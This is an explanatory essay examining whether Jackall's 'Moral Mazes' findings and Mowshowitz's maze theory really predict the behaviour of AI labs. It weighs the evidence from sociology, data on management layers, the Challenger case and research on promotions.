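# Objections to applying Moral Mazes to AI labs

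## What is the claim that AI labs are moral mazes?

A moral maze is an organization in which managers advance by pleasing superiors and managing appearances more than by doing useful work. The phrase comes from Robert Jackall, a sociologist at Williams College, who in the early 1980s asked managers at large American corporations how they decided what was right. He published his answer in a 1983 essay, which won a McKinsey Award from the *Harvard Business Review* (Laroche, 2006), and in a 1988 book. In 2019 and 2020 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz built a general theory of large organizations on that book. Other people have since used the theory to predict the behavior of AI labs, which are companies or divisions of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models.

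The prediction is that as a lab grows, its managers will come to care more about looking successful and safe than about being either. People who raise inconvenient dangers will lose influence, and the lab's leaders will make their most important decisions based on overly favorable information from the managers below them.

### What Jackall found

For *Moral Mazes*, Jackall (1988) interviewed managers at every level of two industrial firms and a large public relations agency. He wanted to learn their "moral rules-in-use", the rules people follow at work regardless of what they profess elsewhere. Jackall explained in *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009) that the title refers both to the labyrinth of a large bureaucracy and to the ethical quandaries people regularly meet inside one. A former vice-president told him that right and wrong at work depend on "what the guy above you wants from you."

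Past a certain rank, managers take one another's competence for granted, and how other people see their work sets them apart. In a large corporation, Jackall wrote, "interpretations of performance, not necessarily performance itself, decide one's fate." Results still count, but mainly as a minimum requirement. A manager responsible for profit who regularly misses his targets will not last, but one who sometimes misses them will still rise if he has the right social skills. Without those skills, he will not rise even if he always hits his targets.

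Each manager combines his subordinates' commitments to targets into a commitment to his own boss. Credit also goes up the hierarchy. A manager in the middle cannot claim an idea as his own, even when it is. His boss hands out the credit, and accepting it reaffirms the manager's loyalty. Jackall noticed that pushing details down the hierarchy spares superiors from knowing too much. A boss asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem and keeps sending it back as not good enough until the subordinate has worked out every detail of the solution the boss wanted all along, so the boss never has to learn what carrying it out will involve.

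When something fails, people look for someone to blame. Jackall described a failed production process that cost one company close to $50 million. The researchers had made part of it work on an experimental scale, and they blamed the engineers for how they put it into practice. The engineers blamed the research.

Nobody in these firms kept track of who had made which decision, so a manager could best escape blame for his mistakes by changing jobs before they came to light. Two of the companies gave bonuses for a high return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what a business owns. A plant manager could quickly raise that figure by putting off maintenance and investment, running down the stock of spare parts and not replacing workers who retired. Managers called this "milking" a plant. The plant decayed later, and the manager's successor looked worse for having to spend heavily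 on repairs. This is a clear example of Goodharting, which means improving a measure instead of what it stands for.

Jackall's best illustration of the moral side of this is the case of an accountant he calls Brady. Brady discovered that his company's chief executive was himself manipulating the accounts, using a slush fund and money from the pension fund. The chief executive had set up a double system of financial reporting, which Brady came to see as partly a spy network to warn of anyone close to discovering the manipulation. Brady felt that if he kept quiet, he would become part of the corruption.

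Jackall asked other corporate managers about the case, and they saw no moral question in it. To them, Brady had broken the rules, which were that a manager doesn't go around his boss, tells him what he wants to hear even when he says he wants dissent, and covers up anything he doesn't want reported. They also thought Brady had plenty of excuses for doing nothing: other executives knew and had let it pass, the matter fell outside his job, and he could always resign. They found his wish for clean hands disingenuous because they believed nobody reached his level without getting them dirty. We learn more from their reactions than from the fraud alone because these managers had no part in the affair.

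### From observations to a theory

Jackall described how managers behaved and linked it to bureaucracy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been a professional trader and founded a startup, wanted to find a mechanism that would produce the same behaviour almost anywhere. His *Immoral Mazes*, a sequence of 17 blog posts (he prefers "immoral" to "moral"), starts with economics and doesn't discuss corporations until several posts in.

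In a perfectly competitive market, many sellers offer the same thing, and the price falls until none of them has anything to spare. Ordinarily, some then leave. Mowshowitz uses "super-perfect competition" for a market that sellers cannot easily leave, so too many stay and all of them end up worse off than in a normal equilibrium. He thinks the market for managers' jobs in a big company is like this. Too many qualified people compete for too few positions, and they have already invested years in trying to get them. They seem about equally able, and nobody can measure well what each one contributes, so ability cannot settle who wins and they compete through sacrifice instead. A manager who won't give up his evenings, his outside interests or his scruples is at a disadvantage against one who will.

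In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), Mowshowitz described managers who put advancement before everything else. They want allies who will do the same, because such allies reliably return favours, so they promote people like themselves and distrust anyone with other priorities. Because they judge character as well as conduct, a newcomer who wants to rise does better to change his priorities than to pretend he has.

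Mowshowitz gives the example of a company that can build a riverside factory in a way that poisons the river or in a way that doesn't, where the clean design costs no more. A manager who argues loudly for the clean design reveals that he cares about rivers. His colleagues then wonder what else he cares about, and whether he will object the next time they want to do something shady for their own benefit. So an ambitious manager may choose to poison the river even though doing so saves no money. Mowshowitz calls the underlying problem motive ambiguity. When a choice suits both a manager's allies and his conscience, his allies can't tell which he was serving, and he can remove that doubt by choosing something that offends his conscience.

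He uses "maze level" for how far an organization, or part of one, works this way, and he expects it to rise with size and age. In an organization with only two layers of people, or at most three, everyone still deals with someone who has something concrete to do. With six or more management layers, he expects careerists to take over by default and to be nearly impossible to remove once in control. A careful founder can slow the process, but founders eventually leave, so on this view every large organization becomes a maze in the end. His remedies are to stay small or to let the organization fail so that a new one can replace it.

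### Arnold's widget company

Raymond Arnold, a developer of LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of this discussion, thought the sequence relied on more assumptions than its practical lesson needed. He set aside super-perfect competition and motive ambiguity and kept the hierarchy. His version starts with a company of two people, a chief executive and a worker who makes widgets. Both are in direct contact with reality, because the worker can see whether the widgets come out right and the chief executive can see whether they sell.

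Suppose a company has one manager between the person who makes widgets and the person who answers directly for the company's results. The manager does neither job, so his contact with reality is weaker, but he talks every day to two people who have that contact. If the company hires more workers, it needs a second manager at the same level. The two managers start talking to each other, and a management culture begins.

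With a second layer of management, the upper managers tell the chief executive whatever the lower managers have told them. The lower managers want promotions and raises from upper managers who never see a widget being made and have only rough signs of progress to judge by. So the lower managers start producing those signs rather than actual progress, which is called Goodharting. Some do this by accident, and others through self-deception or lying.

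A third layer creates middle managers in the strict sense, whose superiors and subordinates are all managers. They never deal with anyone who faces a real-world problem, and every further layer adds another such group. The hierarchy is also now tall enough for people to make a career of rising through it. Those who put promotion first tend to get promoted, and they then decide who else does. The chief executive could in principle check on all this, but evaluating managers is slow and expensive, and there are always urgent problems elsewhere.

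Arnold's main claim is that the problem compounds as each wave of recruits learns from the last. The first managers distort their measures a little. The next managers join a company where people already work mainly to advance, and do so through visible achievement. Their successors learn that they can get by with pretending to achieve, and start to assume that everyone else is pretending too. Eventually, senior managers exchange loyalty and favours, with slide presentations about results serving as tokens, and the company keeps producing value mostly through inertia. Arnold treats each stage as a separate hypothesis that a reader can accept or reject independently.

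Arnold had felt the pull himself at Spotify. He was building a tool to give new employees the right permissions when he discovered that an IT department in another office was building something that overlapped with it. He was surprised by how territorial he felt and how easily he found reasons why his own project should survive, since he tries to guard against this sort of thing. Both teams carried on for about another year, and neither tool quite came to fruition.

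### From corporations to AI labs

Arnold's worry about AI starts from the fact that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, has no test as clear as whether a widget works. Researchers disagree about what counts as progress, and work meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. An organization with so little feedback from the world has less to correct it once its managers begin to perform for one another. Arnold asks readers to imagine that his redundant IT tool had been a research programme speeding up dangerous AI, inside a company whose whole culture made it hard to stop the programme or even talk about it plainly. He was mainly warning non-profit and alignment organizations that were thinking of hiring more people.

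Alex Ray, an AI researcher, applied the idea to AI companies in a LessWrong post in the early 2020s. Ray argued that basically every company of any size turns into a moral maze, and that a company claiming to be an exception has a great deal to prove. A company will probably deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Managers working inside a moral maze will therefore decide when and how to release it.

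Ray concludes from this that a safety plan will almost certainly fail if it depends on everyone in the company thoroughly understanding the risks, and that the only plans worth having are those that work inside a maze. Ray does not spell out what such plans look like, but Brady's story suggests what they would have to survive. If a procedure relies on a mid-level manager to report a dangerous test result against the known wishes of the person who decides on his promotion, he has to do exactly what Jackall's managers thought foolish.

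Another LessWrong commenter made a narrower prediction, about OpenAI. Writing after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the commenter did not take the signature as evidence that he cared about alignment. Citing Mowshowitz's sequence, the commenter said that people at OpenAI could mention existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), but that anyone who showed enough concern to get in the way of corporate goals would be sidelined. This parallels the poisoned river example, with extinction in place of pollution. The prediction is easier to check than Ray's claim because it concerns what happens to particular people's careers.

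Mowshowitz does not seem to have argued at any length that AI labs are mazes, although he now writes mostly about AI. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, he explained mazes and then moved on to AI alignment without connecting the two. He came closest in an early 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, where he argued that people who fear AI should not take jobs building more powerful models at a leading lab just to gain skills and reputation for later. He cited the sequence to support his point that spending years building up skills and reputation this way changes a person. But he said some of this might not apply to OpenAI, because the company was "kind of new and not broken in some of these ways."

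He still expected few people to leave unchanged after three years. He told 80,000 Hours that a worried employee usually learns not to be too loud and to wait for a moment that never comes. The causes he named included stock options and enthusiastic colleagues, both of which could have this effect in a company with no middle managers.

Predicting a lab's behavior from Jackall's interviews requires three assumptions. The first is that the firms he studied were typical of large companies. Jackall thought his findings reached well beyond business, and saw a "deep resonance" between managers' experiences and those of people in universities, medicine, science and politics. The second is that the cause is general, so that insulated management layers or the contest for promotion would produce the same conduct in other industries and decades. The third is that the labs share that cause, with enough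 layers, enough people whose careers depend on promotion, and work that is hard enough to judge. These assumptions can fail separately. Jackall might have described his managers perfectly but found something peculiar to their firms, or the mechanism might be real but the labs too flat for it to operate. Ray's version also requires the maze to govern the decision to deploy, and not only the working lives of the people below those who make it. This point came up at once in an exchange about founders that followed the post.

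## How far does Jackall's evidence reach?

Jackall studied only a few firms closely, so it is hard to judge whether they were typical. Most of his material came from a textile company in the American South (pseudonym Weft Corporation), a chemical company inside a large conglomerate (pseudonym Alchemy Inc.), and a public relations firm. He also gathered some material at 36 other corporations that eventually refused him full access, and he did detailed case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 large organizations, some of them in government.

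It is not entirely clear which managers Jackall mostly talked to. The abstract of his book mentions managers at every level, while his 2009 essay describes a study of upper-middle-level managers. Some of Mowshowitz's readers were puzzled by how little the book's managers resembled the middle managers they knew, and decided that the book was about much more senior people. If they are right, Jackall's evidence bears mainly on managers who had already been promoted many times, and would tell us less about someone who runs a team of twenty.

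### What a few companies can show

Gabriel Henriques, who reviewed Jackall's book for a Portuguese academic journal in 2012, described it as the result of eight years of empirical work. He praised its relevance to the financial crisis but did not discuss how Jackall chose his firms. A 1988 review in Kirkus Reviews, a book trade magazine, was harsher. The reviewer found the book "longer on depth than breadth" because Jackall had such trouble getting into companies, and thought his picture of executives was distorted. The complaint about breadth is fair, although the reviewer counted only the two industrial firms and left out the public relations agency. The charge of distortion is more serious, but the reviewer offers little support for it beyond asking who was buying all the New Age management guides of the time.

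Fieldwork like Jackall's can establish that a pattern exists and show how it works. Managers do not openly state the rules he was looking for, so a questionnaire would probably have missed them. He found them by talking to managers at length and watching how they judged a case like Brady's. But he could not learn from a handful of firms whether most large companies work this way or only some. The whistleblowers are even less help, because an employee whose boss listens and fixes the problem never becomes one. We cannot learn from 18 cases of open conflict how often companies handle a complaint quietly and well.

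Jackall also happened to observe Alchemy at a bad time. A new chief executive took over the parent company in 1979, split it into five companies and told their presidents to fire as many people as possible. Alchemy's new president, whom Jackall calls Smith, filled almost every important position with former associates. The company did well in 1980, and Smith promised too much for the following year, as the economy slid into recession. By late 1981 Alchemy was heading for about 60 percent of its profit target, and even that required creative accounting. Smith survived by firing a few general managers from the old process division and letting them take the blame.

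People in a company going through upheaval have unusually good reasons to watch the boss's mood, and the same managers might have behaved better in a calmer decade. Jackall would probably answer that upheaval is normal, since he believes larger organizations have more frequent and more thorough shake-ups. That may be true, but he gives no figures for it.

The 36 refusals are hard to interpret. Companies usually told Jackall that a study of managers' ethics would bring them no practical benefit, or that the timing was wrong because of "transitions." Sympathetic managers advised him to drop the word "ethics" and write about decision-making and trade-offs. He rewrote his proposal that way, until an academic ethicist who had offered to help him objected that it no longer disclosed what he was studying. Jackall came to see the refusals as part of his findings. He concluded that corporate hierarchies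 are almost always in political turmoil, which an inquisitive outsider can only make worse.

If the companies with the most to hide were the most likely to refuse Jackall access, the ones that let him in were better than average and the book understates the problem. But well-run companies also have little reason to let a stranger study their ethics, and if many of them refused, the book overstates it. Jackall says he finally got in through lucky circumstances unrelated to the merits of his proposal. This makes a strong bias in either direction somewhat less likely, though three firms are still a small sample.

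### Could someone have written the opposite book?

A LessWrong user asked whether Jackall deserved more trust than the average sociologist. The user could imagine another author doing the same kind of research, noticing different features of corporate life and telling the opposite story, without either author being dishonest. Case studies provide examples but don't show what is typical. The user also suspected that once Jackall became known for his thesis, he would have found it hard not to keep confirming it for the rest of his career.

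Nobody who replied defended the book as a representative sample. One person said the idea was at the "interesting hypothesis" stage and had briefly tried to test it by asking whether extra management layers cause dysfunction and whether a company could get the benefits of size by splitting up instead. That person ended up unsure that these were the right questions. Another thought the book should make readers expect more serious problems in large organizations than before, but should not convince them that the whole corporate world is broken in this particular way. This second person pointed out that most organizations are at least somewhat effective at what they are supposed to do.

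The objection is stronger against claims about how common moral mazes are than against Jackall's account of how they work. Another author could surely find a company whose managers would admire Brady. That would be worth knowing, but we would still want to understand why the managers Jackall asked saw no moral question in the case.

Jackall's later work lends some support to the suspicion of confirmation bias. In his 2009 essay, he saw the same patterns in investment bankers, securities regulators, university presidents and big-city mayors, and he argued mostly from public events. When Laroche asked him in 2006 whether women managed differently, Jackall said there was little data on women in large industrial corporations, but that in publishing and public relations he had seen them behave exactly as the book describes. He had at least watched those businesses closely. Still, he found the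 same patterns wherever he looked, and readers of the essay can't easily tell whether the patterns are that general or he stopped looking for exceptions.

Laroche also raised the objection that companies had become flatter and less centralized since the 1980s. Jackall replied that he had done no extensive fieldwork in such organizations and called the matter "an empirical question to be investigated." But he had talked with many people who worked in them and suspected that personal ties might matter even more there than in big hierarchies.

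He gave one example, a supposedly self-governing organization whose staff were almost all highly trained professionals. Whenever some group raised a need, the chief executive set up a committee. The committee worked for a long time and produced a report, and he thanked its members warmly and moved on to the next crisis. Most of the recommendations were never carried out. Newcomers mistook this activity for democracy, but the chief executive and his circle ran everything.

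This sounds much more like a research organization than a textile mill does, so it matters for AI labs. But it is only one anecdote, and it fits poorly with the theories Mowshowitz and Arnold built on the book. Both expect trouble to grow with the number of management layers. If Jackall is right that personal ties matter more when there are fewer layers, a flat structure protects an organization less than they hope, and counting layers is a poor way to tell which organizations are mazes.

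### How many layers did these companies have?

Layers of management nevertheless became the usual measure, and Mowshowitz introduced a wrong number early in the discussion. In a note added to one of his posts, he wrote that the companies in *Moral Mazes* had at least 25 levels of management. His readers calculated that a company with 25 levels would employ about 33 million people if every manager had just two subordinates.

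The number comes from a passage about careers. Jackall describes a man who joined Weft straight from university in 1965 and by age 36 had reached grade 20 of 29, which put him in roughly the top 12 percent of the company's managers. At Alchemy, the corresponding point was grade 13 of 25. Things like pay and status depend on these grades, but a person can move up several of them without any change in who reports to whom.

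The man's career gives a better idea of the real hierarchy. After his training, he was a shift supervisor, night superintendent, department head, assistant plant manager, plant manager and finally group manager, with six plant managers under him. Twice he moved to the same job in a bigger department or mill. He hoped to become vice-president of manufacturing next. By grade 20 he had held about six kinds of post and had few left above him, which suggests that Weft had fewer than ten layers.

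The percentages support the same conclusion. If each manager above the lowest layer has two managers as subordinates, each layer has half as many managers as the one below it, and the top eighth of managers begins only three layers up from the bottom. With more subordinates per manager, it begins even lower. One commenter used this reasoning to estimate at most about 13 layers at Weft and perhaps 15 at Alchemy. Those figures assume that every remaining grade above those career points is a separate layer, which the commenter thought unlikely. Mowshowitz admitted that he had written the note too quickly, and corrected it. He maintained that five or more layers still make for a very different problem from one to three, and this weaker claim is enough for Arnold's argument.

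Jackall's firms look more like modern ones when we compare layers of management instead of salary grades. An employee with 15 years at a very large retail and technology company reported chains of seven to ten people between skilled workers and the chief executive. The company had only eight salary grades from entry-level programmer to the top, about as many as it had layers. Comparing its grades with Weft's would therefore make it look far flatter than it was.

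Rajan and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2003) offers better data on whether companies in general became flatter. It uses a confidential pay survey that recorded who reported to whom among senior managers at more than 300 large US companies between 1986 and 1999. In the 51 companies that took part every year, the average number of people reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 to 7.2, and the average number of managers between the chief executive and the head of a division fell from 1.58 to 1.15. The average division shrank over the same period, so companies had not simply merged their divisions into bigger and more important ones. Part of the change came from some companies abolishing the post of chief operating officer.

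This is good evidence that the top of the hierarchy became flatter, but the change was less than half a layer. The survey also stops at division heads, and each division still had about 3,600 employees in 1999. It leaves out the managers below them, down to shift supervisors, and most of Arnold's middle managers would be in that group. The figures also begin several years after the events at Alchemy, so we can't use them to compare Jackall's firms with others at the time.

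Rajan and Wulf's findings on pay complicate Mowshowitz's argument. In flatter companies, where more people reported to the chief executive, each step up from division head brought a bigger raise. The raise was almost twice as large in companies with ten or more direct reports as in those with fewer than four. The flatter companies also gave their top managers relatively more stock and other long-term rewards. Mowshowitz blames mazes partly on a desperate contest for promotion, which bigger raises could intensify. Owning stock could counter this by giving managers a reason to care how the whole company does. These data don't show which effect is stronger.

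### Reports from large technology companies

No one has surveyed large companies for signs of mazes, so the discussion has relied on people's accounts of their own workplaces. Several of Mowshowitz's readers had spent years in big technology companies, and most recognized a weaker version of what Jackall described. One had seen hints of it everywhere but nothing that matched the book's "level of horror and denial of merit."

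The most useful reports mention particular events. Mowshowitz had written that an ambitious manager will move his family anywhere in the world if the job requires it. One reader's father was a middle manager at a Fortune 500 company with about eight layers between ordinary staff and the chief executive. The company asked him to move, his family objected, and he told his boss he would rather not. He later got a promotion anyway. He also worked shorter hours than his child, a programmer with no wish to manage anyone. One case proves little, but the company met Mowshowitz's standard of six or more layers, and the father was able to refuse a sacrifice that is close to compulsory under the theory.

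Other people's experience fitted the book well. One reader's wife was a senior manager at a large non-profit whose central organization had fewer than a thousand employees. Executives there had to answer messages at all hours, and nobody cared how programs turned out. A vice-president seems to have invented a whole program, which brought in about a thousandth of the money it was supposed to. This left the organization roughly a quarter short of its expected revenue, but the vice-president kept the job. A commenter on Arnold's post about the widget company, *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, had spent over ten years as a middle manager in organizations of more than 1,000 people and mostly agreed that such things happen and are a problem.

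Differences inside one company may matter as much as differences between companies. A software developer at a very large firm wrote that some senior vice-presidents' organizations were more maze-like than others, and that even groups of about 50 people within the same division could have quite different cultures. The developer suspected that competent engineers drift toward the healthier groups and so overrate the company. If cultures vary this much within a company, a single maze level for the whole company would be nearly meaningless, and employees would do better to judge the two or three layers of management directly above them.

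In reply, Mowshowitz agreed that the picture in the book is extreme, and said that neither its examples nor the mazes he had experienced directly were technology companies "as such." He thought the maze in technology has a different structure and extends beyond the company itself, but said the subject was too complex to go into there. When someone asked for evidence for one of his claims, he cited his own experience and that of people he knew, and said that studies of these things "don't exist." So his theory had no direct evidence from the technology industry to support it when people began applying it to AI labs.

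He also gave reasons to think the milder reports were unrepresentative. He argued that people who read his blog or LessWrong value clear thinking, dislike mazes and have probably chosen their jobs accordingly, while a manager who is sacrificing everything to get ahead has no time for a book-length series of posts. He added that people comment online mainly to say that an author is wrong, so readers whose companies don't fit the theory are the most likely to speak up.

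These are reasonable points about a biased sample, and a survey of randomly chosen managers would address them. But the argument about job choice weakens Mowshowitz's case. If people who can't stand mazes have found tolerable jobs at some of the largest companies in the world, those companies must contain many places that are not mazes, or not yet. This fits the developer's account of uneven departments better than the prediction that careerists take over any organization with six or more layers.

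Mowshowitz's remaining reason is that people fail to notice the mazes they are in, because they don't want to see them or have already changed themselves to fit. He says that in the months after leaving several jobs, he came to see them as dramatically more maze-like. This may well happen, but if any employee who sees no maze may simply be unable to see it, then no current employee's impression could ever count against the theory, while reports of mazes would still support it.

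Jackall's own evidence is a problem for this argument, because much of it comes from managers who could clearly describe the maze they worked in. They told him how bosses take credit for ideas and how to move on before being blamed for a mistake. If they could see this while still competing for promotion, a programmer who sees less of it at a technology company may be right that there is less to see.

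Some evidence would hold even if Mowshowitz were right about blindness. The father who refused to move still rose, whatever anyone thought of the company's culture. Researchers could look for more facts like this by checking what happened, over several years, to employees who brought their bosses bad news. They could also interview people about their department before and after they left it. If Mowshowitz's experience is typical, former employees should give much worse accounts than current ones, even if they left on good terms.

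## Is the cause selection or ordinary incentives?

In 2022, a senior engineer at a growing San Francisco Bay Area startup asked on LessWrong how real moral mazes are, and answered that they mostly didn't see any. The engineer was responsible for several teams, roughly a director's job, and had talked to many people with similar jobs elsewhere. In the cases they knew of where a maze was starting to form, the company had moved the people responsible into other roles.

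The engineer did see a lot of Goodharting. Companies set up reviews and scoring guides so that teams work on what helps the business and managers don't just hire and promote their friends. The engineer thought these procedures did more good than harm, but some useful projects score badly on them. For example, if a project is worth doing because it will let the company grow in 18 months, that reason often isn't enough to get it approved. So the engineer would also look for a business metric the project might improve, point out that it could help people earn promotions, or tie it to a decision the company had already made about another team. The engineer didn't lie in these pitches, but did choose arguments to suit the reviewers.

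The engineer has to manage appearances, as Jackall's managers did, but is otherwise nothing like them. The engineer wants the right project to go ahead, and advises other people in middle management to stop looking for self-worth in their work. This fits the incentive explanation, which says that ordinary people behave this way because of how a company measures and rewards them, and would stop if that changed. Mowshowitz relies more on the selection explanation, which says that companies tend to promote people who put their own advancement first, and that those people then promote others like themselves.

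The engineer's own theory was that in a startup, one person's work can decide whether everyone gets rich or gets nothing, so colleagues notice useless activity and stop it. Established technology companies have somewhat more of it, but their engineers will quit if it gets too bad.

A commenter replied that the engineer was looking in the wrong place, because mazes form after a company has grown into a large bureaucracy. By then, middle managers have stopped seeing the procedures as compromises that keep people working toward the company's goals, and treat them as simply how the system works. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from startups, but it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, since both predict more trouble in bigger companies. A taller hierarchy has more promotions at which to filter people, and in a larger workforce each person's work has less visible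 effect on the results.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a manager who buries bad news moves to a department where people report it freely. If he rose because of his character, he should keep burying it, and the new department should get worse. If he was responding to incentives, he should soon start reporting bad news too. The engineer's story about companies that moved the people responsible fits selection slightly better, because removing particular people seems to have been enough. But the engineer doesn't say how those people behaved in their new roles, which is the evidence we most need.

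A company could also keep its managers and change what it rewards. Jackall's plant managers, for example, milked their plants to earn bonuses. If the company held back part of each bonus until it had checked the plant's condition three years later, ordinary managers would have little reason to keep milking them. Careerists would probably stop too, since they follow rewards, but they would then look for a weakness in the new measure. So we would learn most from whether the managers also behaved better in matters the company wasn't measuring.

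A third test is to replace the people at the top. If selection is the main cause, new leaders who dislike careerists should bring a lasting improvement, though a slow one, because the managers below them rose under the old regime. If incentives are the main cause, the new leaders should gradually adopt the old habits unless the targets and bonuses change as well. Something close to this test happened at Jackall's chemical company when Smith became its president. But he seems to have chosen his new managers for their loyalty, and he still had to meet a profit target, so either selection or incentives could explain the creative accounting that followed.

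Selection and incentives can also work together. If ambitious newcomers change their priorities, as Mowshowitz thinks, incentives may have turned a manager into a careerist ten years ago, and he may remain one even if the incentives change back. He would look like a product of selection in all three tests, so the tests are better at showing what would help a company now than how it got into trouble.

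### How strong would the filter have to be?

The selection explanation depends on how much putting your career first improves your chances of promotion. Nobody has measured this, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

Suppose 20 percent of a company's staff are careerists, so the odds that a given employee is a careerist are 1 to 4. If careerists are *r* times as likely as other staff to win each promotion, every promotion multiplies those odds by *r*, and after *n* promotions they are ¼ × *r*ⁿ. The table gives the share of careerists among people promoted *n* times.

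| Each promotion multiplies the odds by | After 4 promotions | After 9 promotions | After 25 promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27% | 37% | 73% |
| 1.3 | 42% | 73% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | almost 100% |

With the weakest filter, careerists are still a minority after nine promotions, which is about as many as a company like Weft could have offered. They reach 73 percent only after 25, the number of levels Mowshowitz at first mistakenly gave Jackall's companies. With the strongest filter, four promotions are enough. So selection could explain almost everything about the top of a large company or fairly little, depending on the strength of the filter, which nobody knows.

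If careerists prefer one another, as Mowshowitz believes, the filter gets stronger as they take over promotion decisions, and the table understates their share. But *r* could also be below 1 in a company whose senior managers can spot schemers and don't want to work with them.

johnswentworth's *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024) puts much of the blame for bloated companies on managers' appetite for dominance. In the comments, a former manager who posts as jmh said that most of the managers jmh had worked with did not behave that way, and neither had jmh. This is some evidence that the filter is weak, but it is one person's impression, and colleagues may not recognize a skilled careerist. Still, if the filter were as strong as in the bottom row of the table, a manager should have trouble avoiding such people.

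### What earlier research adds

One LessWrong reader complained that people writing about mazes had noticed that the sociology of organizations might be important and then decided to reinvent it. When asked what they should have read instead, the reader, who wasn't a sociologist either, had no suggestions but found it hard to believe that nothing existed. Under johnswentworth's post, M. Y. Zuo complained more broadly that at least half of what LessWrong publishes on such subjects involves no literature search "beyond the first page of google scholar", if that. Jackall is himself a sociologist, but other researchers had worked on the same problem for decades, so the complaint has some force.

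Robert Merton, an American sociologist, gave an early version of the incentive explanation in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Officials' raises, seniority and pensions depend on following the rules, so they come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition to Antarctica had interrupted the five years of US residence he needed.

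Nobody in this story is scheming to get ahead, and Merton's officials are, if anything, timid. But Merton did not think new rewards would change them right away, because they had come to believe in the rules. He also asked whether bureaucracies select certain personalities or create them, and left the question for later research.

Rosabeth Moss Kanter came closer to Mowshowitz's theory in *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), her study of a multinational she called Indsco. She argued, as Elliott and Smith (2004) explain in *Race, Gender, and Workplace Power*, that the higher a job is, the harder it is to say what counts as good performance, and the more its holder depends on quick, discreet communication with other managers about murky matters. Senior managers therefore want people they can trust, and they more easily trust people who resemble them. Kanter called the result "homosocial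 reproduction".

There is good evidence that this happens. Elliott and Smith found in survey data on white, black and Latino men and women that most groups gained authority at work under superiors like themselves, and that white men had by far the best opportunities to do so. More recently, Zoe Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that men at a large Asian bank rose faster under male managers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *All Along the Pipeline, Men Promote Men*, this advantage could account for 39 percent of the bank's gender gap in pay.

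These findings support half of the selection explanation, that managers promote people like themselves. We have no comparable evidence that careerists recognize and promote other careerists. Personnel files record sex but not whether someone would do serious harm to please his boss. In Kanter's account, even managers who care deeply about the company could fill it with people like themselves because they are uncertain whom to trust.

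Kanter leaned toward incentives to explain how people behave once they have the job. *Rosabeth Moss Kanter* (Brewis and Pecis, 2019) sums up her view as "roles create people". If women at Indsco supervised their subordinates closely, for instance, Kanter thought this was because they had little power and their own superiors were watching them closely, not because of their character.

### Bad decisions without careerists

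Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger is harder to fit into either explanation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan, a sociologist, was looking for an organization that had broken rules, and NASA seemed to be one. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report made it look as if NASA had "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind."

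Vaughan changed her mind after working through interviews and a collection of more than 200,000 documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) explains that the managers had followed NASA's rules. The shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from some earlier flights. Each time, the engineers found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. The next flights often went well. Over several years, damage that would have alarmed an outsider came to seem normal to the people who dealt with it. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

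Senior officials could not easily notice the pattern, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on briefings from the same engineers who had accepted the risk. On the night before the launch, with very cold weather on the way, the contractor's engineers recommended waiting. They had prepared in a hurry, and errors in their charts undermined their argument. NASA's managers challenged them even more harshly than usual. The contractor's representatives then left the conference call to talk privately, and the contractor's administrators overruled the engineers. When they rejoined the call, people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected. One participant feared a catastrophe but kept quiet, following NASA's norms about who could speak in an engineering decision.

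This is evidence against the idea that careerists are necessary, because the loss of contact with reality that Arnold expects in tall hierarchies happened at NASA among people who sincerely believed they were doing careful work. The NASA case only partly supports the incentive explanation. Worry about cost and schedule mattered a great deal, but Vaughan thinks it worked mainly by shaping what people saw as normal, before they weighed any options. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies that found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

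Vaughan lists Jackall's book among the research that supports the picture of calculating managers, but considers this research far from definitive. It was not designed to study decisions and relied on what people said afterward. Her own documents dated from the time of the decisions, so they are better evidence of what people believed. But NASA's engineers had trained in a profession that associates following rules with safety, and they had little in common with executives competing for bonuses, so Jackall and Vaughan could both be right about the organizations they studied.

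NASA also provides a rough version of the replacement test. Vaughan warned in 1998 that if an organization punishes or replaces individuals without changing their circumstances, their successors will face the same pressures. Five years later, NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and in a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015) Vaughan discusses the similar decision-making process that led to the loss. This is what she would have expected, though some of the same people may still have been at the agency 17 years after Challenger.

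### Promoting the best salespeople

In the studies so far, it is hard to tell how good anyone was at the job. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) avoided this problem in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* by studying sales, where performance is relatively easy to measure. The Peter Principle began as a joke about employees rising until they reach a job they can't do. In the economists' version, firms promote people who excel at their current job over people who would make better managers.

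Benson and colleagues used data from a company that sells sales-tracking software. The data covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms from 2005 to 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Doubling a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by 32 percent. To judge the managers, the researchers compared each worker's sales before and after a change of manager. Having a manager who had sold twice as much as another before promotion reduced each subordinate's sales by about 6 percent.

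That comparison alone could mislead, because a weak seller who gets promoted anyway may have an unusual talent for management. So Benson and colleagues looked at borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm was promoting a lot of workers that month. Among them, too, the better sellers made worse managers. The researchers estimated that if firms had promoted people purely for their potential as managers, the average manager would have been 30 percent better, judged by the effect on subordinates' sales.

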